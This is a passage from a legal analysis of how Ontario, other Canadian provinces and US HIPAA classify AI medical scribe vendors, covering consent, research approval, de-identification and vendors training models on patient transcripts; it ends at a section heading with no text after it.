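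The plan must state the public or scientific benefit the researcher expects. The board has at least five members, including one with no ties to the organization that set it up and one who knows privacy issues. It considers the safeguards, whether the research could reasonably proceed without identifiable information, and whether asking for consent would be impractical. It also weighs the public interest in the research against the public interest in privacy. The researcher may then use the records only for the approved plan and disclose them only as the law requires or the regulation allows.

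A company can be a researcher, because the Act defines one as a person who conducts research. The harder condition to meet is that research must be a systematic investigation designed to produce "principles, facts or generalizable knowledge". A vendor that tests whether models trained on accented speech make fewer medication errors, and publishes the answer, seems to qualify. A vendor that retrains its scribe every month to keep up with competitors does not seem to qualify, although it learns things in the process, because it designed the work to produce a better scribe.

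A vendor that receives records under section 44 is a researcher, not the clinic's agent. A hospital that runs the study itself under section 37(1)(j) can use a vendor as its agent, but it still needs a research plan and an ethics board's approval. That clause applies only if no other permitted use covers the work, so a hospital that calls its project quality improvement can skip the ethics board. This gives hospitals and vendors an incentive to choose the label first and then describe the project to fit it.

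IPC Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 243* (2024) shows how demanding the research route is, even for a university. The University of Toronto ran UTOPIAN, a database built from the records of about 600,000 patients at nearly 600 primary care practices. In 2020 it went from collecting selected fields to collecting essentially the whole chart, including free text and scanned letters, partly because free text is "more amenable to artificial intelligence/text-mining methodology". Some doctors complained anonymously.

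The investigator found no evidence that the university had sold patient information, but the ethics approval had lapsed twice while automatic extraction kept running. In 2018 the university collected records from 33 custodians during a gap of about two months, and in January 2023 it collected more from the practices of 29 physicians. It destroyed the 2023 data. The university had also given custodians a readable summary instead of the two documents the Act requires, the research plan and the board's decision.

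The finding most useful for AI contracts concerns the 2020 expansion. The university emailed the participating doctors about it and treated silence as agreement. The investigator rejected this for such a large change because emails end up in spam folders, busy doctors forget them, and a read receipt shows only that someone opened the message. The investigator found that the university should have obtained clear and unambiguous agreement. Strictly, the ruling covers research agreements under section 44, but a software vendor that announces new training rights by email and proceeds unless the clinic objects is treating silence as agreement in much the same way.

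The investigator left open whether building a permanent database is research, but said section 44 fits separate projects with an end date. For permanent collections, the investigator pointed to section 45, which lets organizations named in the regulation receive records for analysing and planning the health system. The commissioner reviews these organizations' practices every three years. A model that a vendor keeps retraining on new records looks more like a permanent collection. But section 45 wouldn't help a scribe vendor, because its product isn't an analysis of the health system.

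### Selling de-identified records

Section 37(1)(f) permits a custodian to use personal health information for "modifying the information in order to conceal the identity of the individual". Decision 175 is the Ontario commissioner's main ruling on this provision. Commissioner Kosseim singled out the decision as precedent-setting in *Ripe for public debate*.

The case began in 2019, when the *Toronto Star* reported that a company selling record software to primary care practices was anonymizing patient data and selling it. The commissioner's office traced the records to a group of related clinics and companies. One company was the custodian, another removed the identifying details on its instructions, and a third signed the sale agreement for it in March 2013. The buyer had continuing access to a database of up to two million patient records covering visits from 2007 to 2021.

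The investigator concluded that de-identifying records is a "use" under the Act. The companies had argued that it isn't, since privacy law doesn't apply to the resulting data. The investigator reasoned that someone has to handle identifiable records to de-identify them, and if the Act didn't cover that work, no one would be accountable for a leak during it. A custodian may de-identify records without consent, and may have an agent do it, but only in compliance with all of Part II of the Act, which contains the rules on security, accuracy and openness.

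The clinics had fallen short on openness because their privacy policy didn't mention de-identification or sale. The investigator held that a custodian's public statement must describe a routine practice affecting so many people, and its purpose. It made no difference that other custodians' policies also left this out. The clinics rewrote the policy, the companies tightened the sale agreement, and the investigator closed the file without an order.

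The decision has limits as a precedent for AI vendors. An investigator made it, and the file never went to an adjudicator. Everyone accepted that the company doing the de-identifying was an agent, so nobody examined its purposes, and the investigator described it as both an agent and an electronic service provider without discussing how the two roles fit together. The investigator assessed the quality of the de-identification using reports from 2014 and 2018 by the third party whose software had done the work. Both put the risk of identification at "very small", and the investigator had no information to the contrary, but these reports are weaker evidence than an independent test. The first report also came after the companies had signed the sale agreement.

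### Who de-identifies, and for whom

In Decision 175, an agent prepared the data and a separate company bought it. A scribe vendor that de-identified transcripts and then trained on them would fill both roles.

A vendor can de-identify transcripts as the clinic's agent if the clinic tells it to do so and then decides whether to release the result and to whom. Section 37(2) covers this because the vendor is working on the clinic's behalf. If the vendor's standard terms say that it may de-identify customer data and use it as it likes, the vendor has chosen the purpose and will keep the benefit. The permission in section 37(1)(f) belongs to custodians, and the vendor isn't really using it on a custodian's behalf. A vendor that is only an electronic service provider may use the information only as necessary to provide its service, and preparing training data for itself is not part of writing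 the clinic's notes.

Vendors can reasonably respond that a custodian's purpose can be purely commercial. The investigator in Decision 175 found that the data was de-identified so it could be sold, and did not object. A clinic that lets its vendor keep de-identified transcripts in return for a cheaper scribe also has a commercial purpose, and the cap on fees doesn't apply because it covers only personal health information. Getting something in return does seem to be enough, if the clinic knowingly agreed to the exchange. The clinic should be able to say what it agreed to and why, and its public statement should tell patients. It can't do either if it never noticed the clause. Under section 16(2), a custodian that uses information without consent in a way its public statement doesn't cover must generally inform the patients concerned, which could mean everyone who had a recorded visit.

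Once the vendor has properly de-identified the records, most of the Act no longer applies to them. BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025) explains that Canadian privacy law allows organizations to use de-identified data for research and product development without consent. The vendor doesn't need to be anyone's agent to train a model on the records, as long as they are in fact de-identified.

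Neither the clinics nor the university asked patients for permission. The clinics relied on their privacy policy, and the university had doctors put up posters telling patients they could opt out. So the two cases, which together cover the records of up to 2.6 million people, provide no evidence of how many would have agreed to commercial use, let alone to training.

### How much removal is enough

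The Act defines de-identifying as removing any information that identifies a person, or that someone could foreseeably use to do so, "either alone or with other information", but it does not set a method. A 2020 amendment would let Cabinet prescribe requirements for the process, but it is not yet in force. In the meantime, custodians look to the commissioner's *De-Identification Guidelines for Structured Data*, which are not legally binding. *Ontario's IPC updates internationally renowned de-identification guidelines*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the October 2025 edition has more than 100 pages, up from 28 in 2016. Deeth Williams Wall's *Ontario releases updated deidentification guidelines* describes a 12-step process.

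The 2016 edition from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario started with choosing how to release the data, sorting the variables, setting an acceptable level of risk and measuring the risk in the data. The measurement is easiest to see in a table. Take a clinic's patient list with columns for age, sex, the first part of the postal code and diagnosis. Deleting names isn't enough, because a neighbour may know the first three facts about someone and look up the fourth. If *k* rows share the same three facts, the neighbour's chance of picking the right row is

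risk = 1/*k*

A 47-year-old woman whose identifying details match those of three other patients has a re-identification risk of 1/4. If the clinic replaces exact ages with ten-year bands and this puts her in a group of 20, her risk drops to 1/20, or 5%. A table has *k*-anonymity if every such group has at least *k* members.

An assessor then considers who will receive the data. If there is a one in ten chance that the recipient will try to identify anyone, the overall risk for the woman is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.5%. In Decision 175, the assessor judged the buyer's safeguards and motives from questionnaires the buyer filled in itself.

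De-identification is particularly difficult for a scribe vendor, which may still hold the identifiable originals. The vendor could match a de-identified transcript to its original by comparing a few sentences. The definition takes into account whether someone could identify a person "with other information", so records that are de-identified for an outside buyer may still be identifiable to the vendor. It would help if the vendor deleted the originals before training, or if a separate body de-identified the records and gave the vendor only the result.

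Repeat visits also make de-identification harder. Rapports minoritaires' *Analyse critique de De identification Guidelines for structured data* (2026) notes that the Ontario guidelines rest on *k*-anonymity, which is hard to apply when the same person appears several times in a database. Each of a patient's records may match those of 19 other patients, yet that patient may be the only one who came in on a particular set of six dates. The critique suggests differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that no one person's data can change the result much, but acknowledges that it is more complicated and poorly suited to the guidelines' teaching purpose.

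### Free text and voices

Carters' *Ontario IPC Releases Updated De-Identification Guidelines to Strengthen Responsible Data Use* (2025) explains that the guidelines apply to data in a standardized format, such as spreadsheets and databases. A scribe produces almost no data in this format.

In a table, someone can delete the name column and be sure that it is gone. In a transcript, software has to find each name, date and place wherever it occurs, and it misses some. Small error rates add up. Suppose a tool catches 99% of identifying details, a transcript contains 20 of them, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that the tool catches all 20 is

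0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of transcripts would still contain at least one. In a training set of 100,000 transcripts, that is roughly 18,000. With a tool that catches 99.9%, the number falls to about 2,000. These are illustrative figures, and many leftovers, such as a stray date, would identify nobody on their own. In practice misses also tend to cluster. A tool that handles "Smith" well may repeatedly miss an unusual surname, which concentrates the risk on the patients who are easiest to recognize.

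Some details can identify a patient even though they aren't on any list of identifiers. A patient may mention that she drives the town's only school bus, or that her brother's accident was on the news. Software that looks for names and numbers may miss these details, though a person reading the transcript would notice them.

The UTOPIAN project is an example of a serious attempt to de-identify patient records. The university's software scanned the text for names, addresses and numbers and replaced each with a random stand-in. It used different stand-ins in different parts of the same record, so that a reader could not use them to connect the medication list to the allergy list, for example. The software converted scanned letters to text first. Staff checked a sample by hand, and an administrator reviewed each dataset before a researcher saw it. Researchers could not download the data and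 had to promise not to identify anyone.

Even so, the university had never studied how easily someone could re-identify the patients, though it rated the risk as low. The investigator at IPC Ontario therefore declined to decide whether the data was de-identified and recommended a study that included an analysis of a specific dataset. A clinic could reasonably ask a scribe vendor to go beyond a general assurance that the data is "de-identified" and report how many identifying details its tool missed when people checked transcripts like the clinic's by hand.

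Audio recordings are harder to de-identify than transcripts. Software can bleep out a spoken name, but anyone who knows the patient may recognize the voice, and a computer could compare it with a voicemail greeting or an online video. Altering the voice reduces that risk, but it may remove the accents and hesitations that make the recording useful for training speech recognition. A vendor that wants to rely on section 37(1)(f) therefore takes much less legal risk with transcripts than with recordings.

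### The ban on re-identification

Since July 2020, section 11.2 has prohibited anyone from using or trying to use de-identified information to identify a person, unless an Act permits it. The ban applies even to a buyer or model provider that has no contract with the clinic. Wilful breach is an offence, and an individual can be jailed for up to a year. The investigator in Decision 175 expected this to discourage attempts but still wanted the sale agreement to expressly prohibit linking and re-identification.

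Custodians and certain other bodies may re-identify information that they de-identified themselves, but this exception does not list vendors. A vendor could therefore breach the ban on re-identification if it hires an expert to attack its own training data to measure the risk, since the expert would be attempting to identify people. The exception for custodians suggests that the clinic could commission the test instead, with the expert working as the clinic's agent on data that the clinic, or an agent for it, de-identified.

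A vendor that trains a model on poorly cleaned transcripts probably doesn't breach the ban in section 11.2, even if a patient's name survives in the training set, because it isn't trying to identify anyone. It may still have a problem under other parts of the Act. If it was reasonably foreseeable that someone could identify patients from the transcripts, the transcripts were never de-identified. They were still personal health information when the clinic let the vendor have them for the vendor's own use, so the clinic needed each patient's express consent.

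## How Canadian privacy regulators classify AI vendors

An AI scribe vendor's legal role can differ by province because Canadian health privacy law is largely provincial. Since September 2025, the privacy commissioners of Alberta, Ontario, British Columbia, and Newfoundland and Labrador have published guidance on AI scribes. The health privacy statutes in Alberta and in Newfoundland and Labrador, unlike Ontario's, include the role of information manager, roughly a company that stores or processes health information for a custodian. British Columbia has no general health information statute, so its private clinics follow the same privacy law as other businesses.

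| Province | What the regulator calls the vendor | Patient's consent to the scribe | Formal step before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Third-party vendor | Generally required, with express consent as best practice | The custodian ensures that there is an adequate assessment of the vendor |
| British Columbia (private clinics) | Another organization | Express, spoken or written | None required, though the regulator recommends a privacy impact assessment |
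| Alberta | Information manager or affiliate | Written, if the recording device may not be visible | The custodian submits a privacy impact assessment to the commissioner |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Depends on how the custodian classifies it | Implied consent can suffice for an agent or information manager | A specific agreement, if the vendor is an information manager |

A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of how a project will handle personal information and what could go wrong. BLG reports that in the first three provinces, the clinic remains fully responsible for complying with privacy law, whatever the vendor's role.

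### Ontario expects consent

Ontario's privacy commissioner released guidance and a checklist on AI scribes on 28 January 2026. They apply to custodians that develop, buy or use scribes, including hospitals that build their own. Minutti (2026), a senior health policy adviser in the commissioner's office, explains the guidance on the office's behalf in *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck for campus mental health services. She calls the company that supplies the scribe a "third-party vendor", which isn't a role under PHIPA. A third-party vendor could be an agent, an electronic service provider or a complete outsider.

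Her advice on choosing a vendor applies to all three. A custodian may consider others' assessments, such as those behind the province's list of approved suppliers, but must still check for itself whether it is meeting its legal obligations. This is good advice, given the gaps the Auditor General found in the vetting of those suppliers. Minutti also reminds custodians that PHIPA applies during a free trial.

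Her reasoning on consent is harder to reconcile with the statute. She reasons that consent "would generally be required" because PHIPA generally requires it unless the Act permits otherwise, and no provision explicitly permits a scribe to collect, use or disclose patient information without it. But PHIPA doesn't explicitly permit dictation software either, and BLG observes that custodians don't normally ask for consent to use a technology. If the vendor is the clinic's agent, sending it the recording is only a use, for which implied consent is usually enough.

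One likely explanation is that Minutti's statement covers collection as well as use. A scribe records more than a doctor would write down, and the clinic needs a basis for collecting the extra material whatever the vendor's status. Another is that "consent" here may include implied consent. Minutti describes getting express consent and noting it in the chart as a best practice, in line with the rules of several professional colleges, so the legal minimum may be implied consent from a patient who knows what is happening. According to BLG, the commissioner expects the patient to understand that AI will record the visit and that vendors are involved, what the AI collects, and the main risks and benefits.

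The commissioner's office may also want advice that works even when a clinic has misclassified its vendor. Minutti tells custodians to be ready to explain what personal health information is "disclosed to the vendor". If she means "disclosed" in PHIPA's sense, the vendor is not an agent, but she may be using the word in its everyday sense. Scassa, a law professor, writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that a custodian may not share patient information with third parties without express consent. That statement concerns tools that staff adopt without authorization, whose makers are plainly outsiders. A clinic that obtained express consent and accurately described what the vendor does would be safe whether or not the vendor was its agent.

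That consent would cover only the purposes the clinic described. BLG reads the Ontario guidance as allowing training only with valid consent or with data that carries a "very low" risk of re-identification, a standard that audio recordings almost never meet. BLG concludes that this effectively prohibits vendor training. The conclusion is sound for recordings, but a vendor could still try to de-identify transcripts or ask patients directly for consent.

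### British Columbia looks at each company's purposes

British Columbia's guide came out on the same day as Ontario's. It covers private practices and most primary care clinics, but not public bodies, which have a separate statute (OIPC BC, 2026). Sarah McIntosh, a policy analyst at the province's privacy office, told a conference panel that the two laws "don't always talk well together" (LaCasse, 2026, *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance*). Her office has called for a single health information law for more than a decade.

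In the guide, OIPC BC treats the vendor as another organization that may transcribe the visit for the clinic while also collecting information for its own purposes. The clinic must find legal authority for each of these activities, including the vendor's, and must not go ahead if it can't. The clinic also remains responsible for information under its control when another company holds the files. The result is much the same as under Ontario's definition of an agent, but the clinic looks at what is happening to the information and doesn't need to assign the vendor a legal category.

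British Columbia's law also requires that the clinic's purposes be ones a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the patient consents. One consideration is how useful the information is for the clinic's purposes, and OIPC BC specifies that the vendor's purposes don't count. A vendor's argument that training would improve its product therefore carries little weight, unless the clinic can show that it needs the improvement itself. OIPC BC doesn't say that training is always inappropriate, but it asks clinics to find out whether the vendor trains on patient information and to tell patients about every purpose.

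OIPC BC insists on express consent because scribes are new, complicated and different from one another, so patients can't be expected to guess what they do. It also wants consent from anyone else in the room whose voice the scribe may capture, and recommends asking clinic employees, since the scribe records their voices and any personal stories they tell. Policy Options (2026), a public policy magazine, reports that the commissioner wants written consent, but OIPC BC's guide accepts spoken consent and recommends noting it in the patient's file. The commissioner, Michael Harvey, was less strict in CTV News' *B.C.'s privacy watchdog weighs in on health AI boom*. He called notice the minimum and express consent advisable even where the law might not strictly require it, but he was discussing scribes together with other software.

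Policy Options also describes an arrangement in which patients who consent to a scribe also agree to let their data train the model, unless they opt out at registration or later. This would be hard to defend under the British Columbia guide. OIPC BC considers opt-out consent unsuitable for using scribes with patients, and the law bars an organization from requiring consent beyond what is necessary to provide its service. A clinic would need to ask patients separately about using the scribe and about training the model.

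The guide lists many questions for vendors, perhaps because clinics in the province have little else to rely on. Aird & Berlis, a law firm, notes that British Columbia has no central procurement process for scribes. OIPC BC says that no accreditation program in Canada checks a company's claims of legal compliance, and that a vendor's compliance with American or Canadian federal law doesn't show that it complies with provincial law.

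### Alberta's information managers and affiliates

Paauwe and Wagoner (2025) write on behalf of Alberta's privacy commissioner in *AI Scribes in your practice* that a scribe vendor "likely acts as an information manager" for the custodian. BLG reports that Alberta treats vendors as affiliates. Digital Policy Alert (2025), which tracks technology regulation, uses both terms in its summary of the commissioner's September 2025 guidance.

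These descriptions are compatible because "affiliate" is the broader term in Alberta's *Health Information Act*. It includes a custodian's employees, volunteers, contractors and information managers. A nurse on staff is an affiliate but not an information manager, whereas a company that processes recordings is both. "Affiliate" is Alberta's nearest equivalent to Ontario's "agent". Section 66 of the Act requires a custodian to have a written agreement with an information manager. Paauwe and Wagoner's "likely" is sensible because a vendor whose software ran entirely on the clinic's own computers might never handle any health information.

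Alberta is stricter than the other provinces about what custodians must do before they first record with an AI scribe. They must submit a privacy impact assessment for any scribe they use, according to OIPC Alberta's news release (2025), and this duty comes from section 64 of the Act, not just from the guidance. According to Digital Policy Alert, the commissioner expects vendors to describe the tool's design, its training data, where they host it, and what it can log and retain. An Ontario clinic would have to obtain most of this information from the vendor on its own. Paauwe and Wagoner add that the commissioner's office had not reviewed any of the products in Canada Health Infoway's licence program, so an Alberta doctor with a federally subsidized licence must still submit the assessment.

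BLG attributes Alberta's consent rule to a provision that requires written consent before a custodian collects health information with a device the patient may not be able to see. The rule doesn't depend on the vendor's status. A clinic could comply by putting the recorder in plain view, but BLG recommends asking for consent anyway.

Digital Policy Alert reports that contracts must prohibit unauthorized uses, such as AI training. BLG goes further and states that consent cannot justify training on personal health information in Alberta. This seems to follow from its account of the Act, under which custodians may collect health information only where the law expressly authorizes it, even if the patient agrees. A clinic that recorded more than it needed so that its vendor would have training material would therefore lack authority even with a signed consent form.

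That reasoning is weaker for transcripts the clinic properly collected for care, because training on them afterwards is a use or a disclosure. Alberta's Act allows disclosures with patients' consent. A company that received transcripts this way would no longer be acting as an affiliate, a possibility BLG doesn't discuss. BLG's reading is strongest for a vendor acting as an affiliate, because the vendor gets its authority from the custodian and a patient's consent doesn't obviously expand that authority.

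OIPC Alberta's *AI: Guidance for Small Custodians on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is less absolute. It warns custodians that they may lack authority for some of a provider's secondary purposes, such as reinforcing the AI's learning, finding sales opportunities or running technical diagnostics. Where they lack authority, it tells them to have the service customized or the use of the information limited. A vendor that keeps logs to trace faults would probably say it is just providing the service, so a careful Alberta clinic should settle the purpose of those logs before signing.

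A March 2026 guide from OIPC Alberta, written for public bodies under a different statute, lists the risk that a cloud provider will use personal information for its own purposes, such as training AI models or de-identifying the information. The office thus seems to regard de-identification itself as a use for the provider's own purposes when the provider does it for itself, which supports the stricter reading of Ontario's rules on de-identification.

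### Newfoundland and Labrador lets the role decide

The commissioner's office in Newfoundland and Labrador published its guidance after the other three and drew on Ontario's and British Columbia's. At the panel LaCasse covered, J. Ruth Marks, an analyst at the office, explained that it wanted custodians to think about their relationship with the vendor because that relationship affects consent. If the vendor is an agent or an information manager, the custodian doesn't need express consent to use the scribe, but the patient's consent must still be knowledgeable, even if implied. The office also allowed for relationships it hadn't anticipated.

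One would expect Ontario's Act to work the same way, since both statutes treat an agent as working within the custodian's own operations, but Ontario's office steers custodians towards asking every patient. Part of the difference may come from the statutes. Newfoundland and Labrador has a named role that fits most scribe vendors, with a required form of agreement, while an Ontario custodian has to choose between two roles, agent and electronic service provider, whose rules overlap heavily. Ontario's professional colleges also push towards express consent, so the commissioner would have gained little by telling doctors that the privacy statute requires less.

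A weakness of the Newfoundland and Labrador approach is that a custodian may classify its vendor wrongly. If it relies on implied consent and later discovers that the vendor was training a product, it will have sent out every recording on the wrong basis. Asking each patient for consent takes a minute of the visit and reduces that risk, provided the clinic tells patients what the vendor actually does.

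### The joint resolution and the federal guidance

On 15 September 2026, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted a resolution on AI in health and health research. They address "AI system developers and service providers" as a group and don't assign vendors to any statutory role, which would be difficult across so many statutes. They also note that one party can have several roles, such as a developer that does its own health research.

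The regulators want governments to update their laws, consult privacy regulators and the public, and legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have a governance framework based on risk assessments. The last request suggests they don't think existing law clearly imposes this duty on vendors. Most statutes put the main burden on the custodian, and a company further down the chain has obligations mainly through its role or contract.

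Several of the requests to developers bear directly on model training:

- Developers should know where the training data for each system came from and that someone obtained it lawfully.
- They should build in controls so that a system handles personal information only as privacy law permits.
- Privacy settings should be as protective as possible by default.
- Customers should be able to audit the system.

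A small scribe vendor would struggle with the first request, because it rarely knows what data the model provider used to train its foundation model. The request for protective defaults would presumably mean that training on customers' data is off until a customer turns it on.

The regulators also ask for training data that is accurate, representative and complete, which is hard to reconcile with their preference for de-identified or synthetic data. Improving a scribe that makes errors with a Newfoundland accent or with speech after a stroke probably requires recordings of people who speak that way, and voices are very hard to de-identify. The resolution doesn't explain how a developer should get these recordings, though express consent and approved research are the obvious routes.

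When they published the resolution in October, the FPT Privacy Regulators (2026) also called for more detailed national ethics rules on AI research and better training for ethics board members. They committed to coordinating enforcement, guidance and public education as far as possible. This would help with vendors that sell the same product nationally, because each commissioner otherwise sees only part of a vendor's conduct.

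The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) released guidance on 10 September for businesses subject to PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law. It helps them assess a service provider's approach to privacy before hiring it and decide what the contract should contain. The business remains responsible for information it transfers to a provider for processing. Comments closed on 4 December, and the office may revise the document. The guidance isn't specific to AI or health care, but it would be useful to a scribe vendor choosing a model provider, because the vendor is then the business transferring people's information.

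### What the guidance can't do

None of these documents is binding in the way a statute or an order is. OIPC BC describes its guide as information only, not a decision or finding, and OIPC Alberta's disclaimer states that its guidance does not bind the commissioner. Departing from a checklist is not in itself a violation, but following one doesn't guarantee that the commissioner will side with the clinic after a complaint. Ontario's commissioner can respond to a complaint with orders and penalties, while Newfoundland and Labrador's office, LaCasse reports, has no power to make orders.

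The guidance remains the best available evidence of how a regulator would approach a case. It is weaker evidence of a vendor's legal status, because the regulators wrote it to help clinics act carefully, not to settle definitions. Minutti's phrase "disclosed to the vendor" is not a ruling that vendors are outsiders, and Paauwe and Wagoner's "likely" is not a ruling that vendors are information managers.

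### Whether patients should refuse

The regulators accept scribes with conditions. McIntosh said that her office did not aim to discourage their use, and BLG doesn't expect any of the three regulators it studied to challenge their use. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that patients should refuse scribes in *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care*, published by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. They argue that a clinician's review doesn't guarantee an accurate note, that saving time isn't the same as improving access to care, that scribes could deepen inequality, and that adopting them serves commercial interests at the expense of privacy.

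Doctors who use the tools dispute some of this. Glauser, a journalist writing for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that physicians find scribes accurate when they check the notes, and cites a Toronto geriatrician who could look at his patients instead of his laptop. LaCasse cites an OntarioMD-led trial of 150 physicians as the source for estimates that scribes can save clinicians more than ten hours a week. That answers the complaint about workload but not Pettigrew and Longhurst's point about access, because doctors may spend the saved hours at home instead of on extra appointments. That could also be a good outcome, given how tired many family doctors are.

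The commercial objection matters most for the vendor's status because the definition of an agent excludes a vendor with its own plans for the recordings. Regulators respond by forbidding or restricting those plans and making the clinic responsible for enforcing the limits. If every clinic enforced them, the privacy argument for refusing would be much weaker, and the main remaining concern would be the ordinary risk of a security breach. But a small clinic can't inspect a vendor's servers, and consent doesn't fix that. The Logic, a business news outlet, points out that patients can find it hard to know what they are agreeing to when the scribe is a commercial product.

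A blanket refusal also treats a vendor that deletes everything the same as one that trains on every visit. A patient who wants to tell them apart could ask whether anyone keeps the recording and whether anyone trains on it, and decline if the clinic doesn't know. In British Columbia, the clinic must give the patient a clear way to say no, and the doctor must be ready to take notes another way without changing the level of care.

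## The equivalent roles in American and European law

A scribe vendor that sells in several countries may offer an Ontario clinic a contract it wrote for American hospitals, or cite its European compliance as a sign of good practice. Neither shows that the vendor complies with Ontario law, but the foreign rules are useful because they settle some questions that Ontario's Act leaves open, such as how a vendor may bring in a subcontractor and what its status becomes if it starts using the data for its own purposes.

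In the United States, the closest equivalent to an Ontario agent is a business associate under the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). In the European Union, it is a processor under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept the GDPR's main provisions on processors when it left the EU.

### The business associate

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which are health plans, the clearinghouses that convert insurance claims, and some health care providers. Under *Security and Privacy* in the eCFR, the American government's online edition of its regulations, a provider is covered only if it sends health information electronically in certain transactions, such as insurance claims. So a doctor who takes only cash may fall outside HIPAA, along with the doctor's scribe vendor.

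The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines a business associate as a person who creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a covered entity's behalf, for a regulated function such as data processing, quality assurance or billing. *Business Associates*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the example of an independent transcriptionist who works for a physician, and a scribe vendor does much the same job with software.

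Ontario's definition of an agent excludes anyone acting for their own purposes. The American definition of a business associate does not, and the contract and the regulation limit the vendor's purposes instead. A vendor that misuses transcripts is therefore still a business associate, but it has breached those limits.

American regulators also use the word "agent", but with a different meaning. A clinic can be liable for a business associate's violations if the associate is its agent under general federal agency law. Whether an associate is an agent depends mostly on how much control the clinic has over the associate's work.

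The clinic and vendor need a written contract. Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures* (2018) contains the required terms, under which the vendor must, among other things:

- use the information only as the contract permits or the law requires
- protect it, and report breaches and unauthorized uses
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions
- let the health department inspect its practices and books
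- return or destroy the information when the contract ends, "if feasible"

If returning or destroying the information isn't feasible, the contract's protections continue, and the vendor may use what it keeps only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction. A vendor might say that it can't remove one clinic's transcripts from a trained model. If the model's weights count as patient information, which is a separate question, this clause would not leave the vendor free to keep selling the model.

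The contract also can't authorize the vendor to do anything that would break the privacy rules if the clinic did it. Section 17 of Ontario's Act sets nearly the same limit, but the American regulation has two exceptions, one for the vendor's own administration and one for combining several customers' data.

### The vendor's own administration

A contract may let the vendor use patient information when necessary to carry out its legal responsibilities or for its "proper management and administration," a phrase the regulation doesn't define. Some uses seem clearly permitted, such as when a vendor looks up which visits it processed to settle a billing dispute, or shows a transcript to its lawyer after a clinic sues over a bad note. Unless the law requires the disclosure, the vendor needs reasonable assurances of confidentiality from an outsider before giving it information for these purposes.

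HHS guidance doesn't settle whether training a product counts as "proper management". It tells covered entities that they may not share information for the vendor's "independent use or purposes", except as needed for its proper management and administration, but it doesn't define that phrase. A vendor can argue that a software company that never improves its software is badly managed. But the use must be "necessary", and the vendor can usually run its business without training on data from this clinic's patients. An exception broad enough to cover building new products would also leave very little of the rule.

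The definition of a covered entity's "health care operations" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also lists "business planning and development" separately from "business management and general administrative activities". This suggests that the drafters didn't think of development as a kind of administration. The evidence is weak, because the list describes the clinic's activities and not the vendor's.

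Keeping logs fits the exception better than training does. A model provider that keeps requests for a few days and scans them to catch criminals using its service is protecting its business, and a contract could plausibly permit this as administration. In Ontario, however, the provider would have to show that it needed the same logs to serve the clinic.

### Combining several clinics' records

The other exception covers data aggregation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a business associate may combine the records it holds for different covered entities to analyse those entities' own health care operations. A vendor serving forty clinics could measure how often each clinic's notes omit a medication and tell each one how it compares with the rest. Ontario's regulation allows similar pooling only for two named bodies.

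Vendors can reasonably argue that pooled training also qualifies, because training is a statistical analysis of the combined records and health care operations include improving quality. The argument is strongest if the resulting model serves only the forty clinics that contributed.

The argument is much weaker for a product on general sale. Aggregation is a service the vendor provides to the clinics whose records it combines, and a clinic that signs up next year contributed no records. The definition of health care operations also excludes studies whose primary purpose is to obtain generalizable knowledge. A training run may not be a "study", but a shared model is valuable to the vendor because what it learns from one clinic's records works at other clinics.

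Oregon's health authority reads data aggregation narrowly in its own rules. Under *OAR 943-014-0420*, a business associate may aggregate the authority's data only to give the authority an analysis of its own health care operations. The rule governs only the authority's contractors, but other customers can put the same limit in their contracts.

### De-identification as a way out

American law gives vendors the most freedom when they de-identify records. A covered entity may give a business associate patient information to de-identify even if the covered entity will never use the result. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* applies this to organizations that exchange records between providers. De-identifying is itself a use of patient information, so the organization's contract must authorize it. Once the organization has properly de-identified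 the information, it may use the result for any purpose, subject to other laws.

One contract clause can therefore let a scribe vendor train a commercial model on data from the clinic's visits. The vendor is a business associate while it removes the identifying details, but HIPAA's privacy rules no longer apply to the data that remains.

The vendor can meet the standard by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. It can also meet it by removing eighteen listed types of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The list includes names, most dates and voice prints, so raw audio doesn't qualify. It ends with a catch-all for unique characteristics, which may cover a remark such as the one about the town's only school bus. But a vendor that never read the transcript would say it had no actual knowledge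 that the remark could identify someone. Ontario's definition depends on what is reasonably foreseeable, so not having read the transcript is a poor defence there.

### Cloud hosts and model providers

The health department has been clear about companies further down the chain. Its cloud guidance, summarized on the legal publishing site JD Supra, treats a cloud host that stores patient information as a business associate even if the information is encrypted and the host has no key. The department has a narrow exemption for mere conduits, such as the postal service. According to *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services*, by the law firm Bricker Graydon, it covers companies that only transmit the information.

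A model provider that turns a transcript into a draft note does more than transmit it, so it is probably a business associate even if it deletes everything within a second. It needs a written contract with the scribe vendor, but the clinic needn't sign anything with the provider. The vendor must pass on its own restrictions to the provider, and the vendor itself breaks the rules if it knows of a pattern of violations by the provider and doesn't act. Ontario's Act has no such explicit arrangement for an agent's subcontractors.

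Bricker Graydon also notes the department's warning that a cloud provider's service agreement must be consistent with its business associate contract. A vendor may have signed a careful HIPAA contract while the provider's standard online terms still allow the provider to reuse customer data, so the clinic's lawyer needs to see both.

A company that receives only de-identified data isn't a business associate. HHS confirms this for cloud providers in *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*.

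### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

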